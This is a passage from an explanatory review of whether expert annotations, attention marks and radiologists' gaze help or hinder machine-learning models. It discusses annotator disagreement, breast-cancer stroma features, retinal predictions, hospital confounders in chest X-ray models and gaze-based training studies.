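*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators consistently differ. These estimates can help distinguish an occasional slip from a lasting preference, although a lasting preference can also be mistaken.

Highlights alone are often not enough for this kind of check. *LiTEx* (2025) classified the written explanations for 1,002 items whose labels annotators agreed on, and found more than one type of reason for 61.2% of the items. In one example, two people both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One reasoned that people don't usually wear them together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Merging would treat these marks as perfect agreement.

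Some of these differences come from annotators' habits. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that one annotator relied on general world knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%, on largely the same items. A model trained mainly on one person's marks could learn that person's habits along with the evidence.

A reviewer can also check whether marked evidence is sufficient without knowing what anyone else marked. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), one expert marked the facts in ten human rights cases that supported the court's finding of a violation. A second expert saw only the marked text and judged whether it supported the outcome and was enough to decide it. If two different sets of marks both pass, they are probably separate, valid ways to justify the label. If one fails, it may be a mistake or depend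 on context the reviewer couldn't see.

In the film review, this check would probably accept "checking my watch" even though only one person marked it. Researchers could use such cases for the deletion test from the harbour bridge example. The test would show whether a model trained on the majority vote answers as well from the minority's evidence as models trained on the union or on labels alone. It would miss any evidence that all the annotators overlooked.

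## Medical images with predictive signs that experts had not marked

To find evidence that every annotator overlooked, researchers need an outcome that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as whether a patient was alive five years later. Medical records contain many such outcomes, and two studies from the 2010s used them to find signs that experts had not been using. But models trained on medical images also pick up unmarked signs that indicate where an image was taken and little about the disease.

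### The tissue around a breast tumour

Pathologists grade a breast cancer by examining its epithelial cells, which are the cancerous ones. They check whether the cells form tubes, how abnormal the nuclei look and how many cells are dividing. The method dates from 1928, and in 2011 standard grading still did not include the stroma, the supporting tissue around those cells.

Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, built software that measured 6,642 features of the epithelium and stroma in microscope images of breast cancer. They trained a model to predict five-year survival for 248 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, then tested it on 286 patients from Vancouver General Hospital. The Vancouver patients it rated as high-risk had significantly worse survival than those it rated as low-risk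 (P = 0.001). Pathologists' routine grades did not significantly separate the same patients by survival (P = 0.29).

Eleven features contributed reliably to the predictions, and three of them described the stroma. For example, patients tended to do better when the stroma formed large unbroken areas than when thin cords of cancer cells ran through it. A model using only the three stromal features separated the Vancouver patients (P = 0.004), and so did a model using only the eight epithelial ones (P = 0.02). Beck and colleagues call the stromal model the stronger predictor, but a smaller P value doesn't establish that. It is safer to conclude that each tissue can help predict survival without the other, much like the two passages about the harbour bridge.

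An explanation loss based on the regions pathologists use for grading would have penalised the model for relying on the stroma. The model could still have predicted survival from the epithelium, and its accuracy might have seemed good enough that nobody would have noticed it was not using the evidence in the stroma. This is an inference, because Beck and colleagues did not train such a model.

The software did learn from some expert marks. A pathologist labelled small patches in 158 images as epithelium or stroma, which trained the software to measure the two tissues separately. The labels identified the tissue without ranking its importance, so the software could use a pathologist's knowledge of anatomy without the assumption that only the epithelium matters.

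### Sex and heart disease in retinal photographs

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes models trained on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. In a test on 12,026 other patients, the age predictions were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 for always guessing the average age. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and it was also 0.97 on 999 patients from an American screening service.

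Experts could not have marked signs of a patient's sex in these images, because nobody had thought there were any. A developer who wanted marks would have had to use ones made for another task, such as finding damaged blood vessels. Marks on the vessels would probably have suited the model that predicted systolic blood pressure, but discouraged the model that predicted sex from using the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists looked at 100 attention maps for each prediction without knowing what the model was predicting. For blood pressure, they found that the maps highlighted vessels in 98% of cases. For sex, the maps highlighted vessels in 71% of cases and the optic disc in 78%.

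Poplin and colleagues did not train on marks either, so this is also an inference, and a weaker one than for the breast cancer study. The maps came from smaller models trained separately, and the researchers did not test them by removing the highlighted parts. Restricting a model to a familiar region can also help. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) describes a study in which a model predicted high blood pressure better when given only the extracted blood vessels, though its AUC was only 0.65.

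The result for heart disease is less striking than the one for sex. The model predicted heart attacks and other major cardiac events over the next five years with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Combining the model with SCORE also gave 0.72. The photographs may therefore have provided only a new way to estimate known risk factors, such as age. These figures are rough because there were only 105 events to predict.

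### Signs of the hospital and of the patient's race

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where the hospital could not help distinguish patients, the model's AUCs were 0.805 and 0.733.

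To see how the clue affected learning, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They tested the models on new X-rays from the same hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
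| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the models looked on familiar hospitals, while every unequal split did worse than the equal one in Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column could each be off by almost 0.1.)

The best argument for expert marks is that they can help stop a model from relying on features that aren't signs of disease. Radiographers place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right, and the token helped a model recognise the hospital. A radiologist marking signs of pneumonia would never mark the token, so an explanation loss would penalise a model for using it.

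Some unmarked clues are harder to exclude. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) found that models can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.97 and 0.99, and it stayed at 0.96 or above on X-rays from other hospitals. Body mass index, breast density and diagnoses did not explain the result, since models given only that information did little better than chance.

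The researchers also froze a model trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. So the disease model had picked up information about race, although this doesn't show that it used that information in its diagnoses. Banerjee and colleagues worry that if a model did use race and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way to tell.

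Predicting race from an X-ray is much like predicting sex from a retinal image, because in both cases a model recovers a recorded fact about the patient that experts could not see in the image. Poplin and colleagues present the retinal result as an opening for medical research, while Banerjee and colleagues present the X-ray result as a danger. Both views are reasonable, because a sign can be real and still be a bad basis for a particular decision.

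### Do marks keep a model away from bad clues?

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on two tasks in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In each, they paired a misleading clue with the disease in most of the training X-rays and reversed the pairing in the test X-rays. For enlarged hearts, the clue was which of two medical centres took the X-ray, and the "mark" was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image. For pneumonia, the clue was whether the X-ray beam entered the chest from the front or the back, and the marks were boxes around the signs of disease.

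They compared several ways to use the marks. GradMask penalises input gradients outside the marked region, much as Ross and colleagues' method does. ActDiff makes a copy of each X-ray with the pixels outside the mark shuffled, then penalises the model for representing the copy and the original differently. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two representations apart and trains the model to make this harder. As a control, the researchers trained a model on the shuffled copies alone. The table gives each model's AUC on complete X-rays. The last column shows how much the parts of the image that most influenced the pneumonia model overlapped with the boxes when the clue was present.

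| Training | Heart, clue reversed | Heart, no clue | Pneumonia, clue reversed | Pneumonia, no clue | Overlap with boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 8 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 5 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 8 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 5 |

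The marks did help against a misleading clue. When the clue was reversed, the pneumonia model trained without the marks had an AUC of 0.20, far worse than chance, and ActDiff raised it to 0.68. Some of that gain did not require detecting pneumonia, since a model that ignored the image entirely would have scored 0.5.

The same training lowered performance when there was no clue to suppress. ActDiff cut the pneumonia AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, and in general the methods that helped most on this task with the clue present did the most harm without it. Useful evidence outside the boxes would explain this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Healthy X-rays have no signs of pneumonia to put a box around, so a model may learn to recognise the masking. ActDiff was also unstable, and when there was no clue its AUC on hearts varied by about 0.20 between runs.

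ActDiff did best on pneumonia when the clue was reversed, but it had the lowest overlap with the boxes (last column). Across all the runs on real X-rays with a misleading clue, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between overlap and accuracy, although they found a clear one on simple artificial images. They had expected a model that used the right part of the image to generalise better, but came to doubt that attribution maps can diagnose poor generalisation at all.

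One reason is that a bad clue can be in the same place as the valid evidence. When Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. A box around the lungs would still contain many of those regions. Viviano and colleagues add that a model can learn a pattern from inside the marked region and then respond to the same pattern elsewhere. They studied small datasets with extreme clues. They also did not test misplaced boxes, the control that HINT and SCR had failed, so it is unclear how much the position of the marks mattered.

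If someone can name a clue that the model should ignore, it may be better to target that clue directly. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a classifier so that its internal representation did not depend on the direction of the X-ray beam. This classifier did better on X-rays from outside hospitals than one trained in the ordinary way. With this method, an expert specifies what the model should ignore, and the model remains free to use signs that nobody has thought of.

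### Training on radiologists' eye movements

Drawing boxes takes time, whereas an eye tracker can record where radiologists look as they work. Gaze is also less selective than boxes, because it includes places the radiologist checked and found normal, and can include a tumour the radiologist looked at but did not recognise. A model trained on gaze could therefore learn from a sign its annotator missed, as long as the annotator had looked at it.

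Early results were encouraging. *Follow My Eye* (2022) reports that training with gaze data improved three kinds of classifier and reduced overfitting when there were few training images. But the gaze data often came from very few people. *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology*, for example, used 1,083 chest X-rays, all read by one radiologist.

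In *GazeRIB* (2026), Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues asked how much the number of readers matters. Five radiologists and three residents each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. For every reading, software darkened the parts of the X-ray that the reader had not looked at. The researchers trained models on these darkened images, froze their weights, and trained a new final layer on the complete X-rays. They tested the models on grading the severity of lung disease in 2,897 X-rays from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and on telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones in two outside collections. The table shows changes, in percentage points, from a model trained without gaze data, averaged over seven kinds of model.

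| Whose gaze | Emory, F1 | SIIM collection, AUC | MIMIC-Eye collection, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| All eight | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

One reader's gaze left about 21% of an X-ray visible, and the combined gaze of all eight left about 45% visible. Adding readers may have helped by restoring evidence that a single reader's gaze would have left hidden. The individual results also support some caution about relying on one expert, because the radiologist whose gaze helped most at Emory ranked last of the eight on both outside collections.

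The gains over the model without gaze are hard to interpret because that model had only its final layers trained, while the gaze models had their whole network trained first. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the value of gaze from the value of extra training. Comparisons between groups of readers are fairer. Groups with more readers also supplied more training images, but the number of images can't fully explain the differences, because the five radiologists supplied 68% more images than the three residents without producing better results. Training on randomly darkened images would show how much the readers' choices contributed.

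Developers have since used gaze on a larger scale. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, pretrained a vision-language model on more than 30,000 moments of gaze from five radiologists, including the order in which they looked at things. By several measures, its reports agreed with radiologists' reports better than earlier models' reports did. The earlier models also differed in many other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of gaze.

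More fundamentally, good scores on these tests can't show that gaze training avoids human blind spots, because people also supplied the answers counted as correct. Lee and colleagues graded their model's reports against radiologists' reports, and the correct grades at Emory were the median of several readers' ratings. If every radiologist overlooks a sign, a model that uses it gains nothing on these tests and may score lower.

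*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) used an AI model to write example reasoning for training a general vision-language model. In one version, the reasoning could refer only to places where a person had looked. In another, the AI model writing the examples could skip some of those places and add others. After reinforcement learning without any gaze reward, the model trained on the second version was 1.5 percentage points more accurate, and its gaze pattern also matched people's more closely.

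Other developers still treat a match between a model's attention and experts' attention as an achievement in itself. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) takes the resemblance between its model's attention and radiologists' gaze as a sign that the model captures expert-like attention. Viviano's results are a reason to ask for stronger evidence, such as a test in which the regions radiologists looked at are hidden.

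### How to tell an overlooked sign from a spurious one

Testing a model at a new hospital can expose some misleading signs, but not those found at every hospital. It exposed the pneumonia models that had learned to recognise Mount Sinai, and the stromal features remained predictive in Vancouver. But doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" often show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a model may learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients, the ones it is supposed to find. Such a model could still do well at every hospital. The signs of race also remained predictive at new hospitals.

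A real sign can also fail when a model is tested on patients from another hospital. When Beck and colleagues repeated their analysis with tissue labels from the Dutch hospital only, the model no longer significantly separated the Vancouver patients. The stroma was presumably as informative as before, but the software had become worse at recognising it on slides from another laboratory.

Researchers can break the link between a clue and the disease, but only if they already suspect the clue. Zech and colleagues did this by making the rate of pneumonia the same in both hospitals' data, and the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals nearly disappeared. For collapsed lungs, researchers could test a model on patients who have not yet had a drain.

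Removing a region works best when the sign is in one place. Banerjee and colleagues blanked out each ninth of the X-rays in turn and retrained the model, and the AUC for predicting race stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 every time. The missing ninth could still be informative, because models trained on one ninth alone reached AUCs from 0.60 to 0.88, so most parts of the X-ray could stand in for the others. Even when removal does locate a sign, it doesn't show whether the sign is valid evidence, such as a tumour, or a spurious cue, such as a metal token.

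A biological explanation is the most persuasive evidence but takes the longest to find, and there is now a fair amount of this evidence for breast cancer. *Identification of Prognostic Molecular Features in the Reactive Stroma*, also from 2011, found that stromal gene activity divided 295 patients with early breast cancer into groups with different survival. Those patients came from a series led by one of Beck's co-authors, so they probably overlap with the patients in Beck's study. More recently, *Reactive Stroma as a Transversal Prognostic Biomarker for Metastasis in Breast Cancer* linked an active stroma to the spread of the disease, whatever the tumour's molecular type. Neither paper confirms the three features that Beck's software measured, but together they make it unlikely that the stroma was predictive only because of how a laboratory prepared its slides.

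Some of the retinal signs are better understood than others. *Integrating electrocardiogram and fundus images for early detection of cardiovascular diseases* (2025) cites work linking the width of retinal arteries, which a model could measure, to age, sex, blood pressure and smoking. For sex, Poplin's maps also highlighted the optic disc, but they don't show which feature of the disc the model used.

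None of these tests measured how much accuracy a model would have lost if it had been trained to follow experts' marks. Measuring that would require training one survival model on both tissues and another with a penalty for using the stroma, then comparing their predictions for patients at a hospital that supplied no training data. Researchers could start with the images that Beck and colleagues made public.
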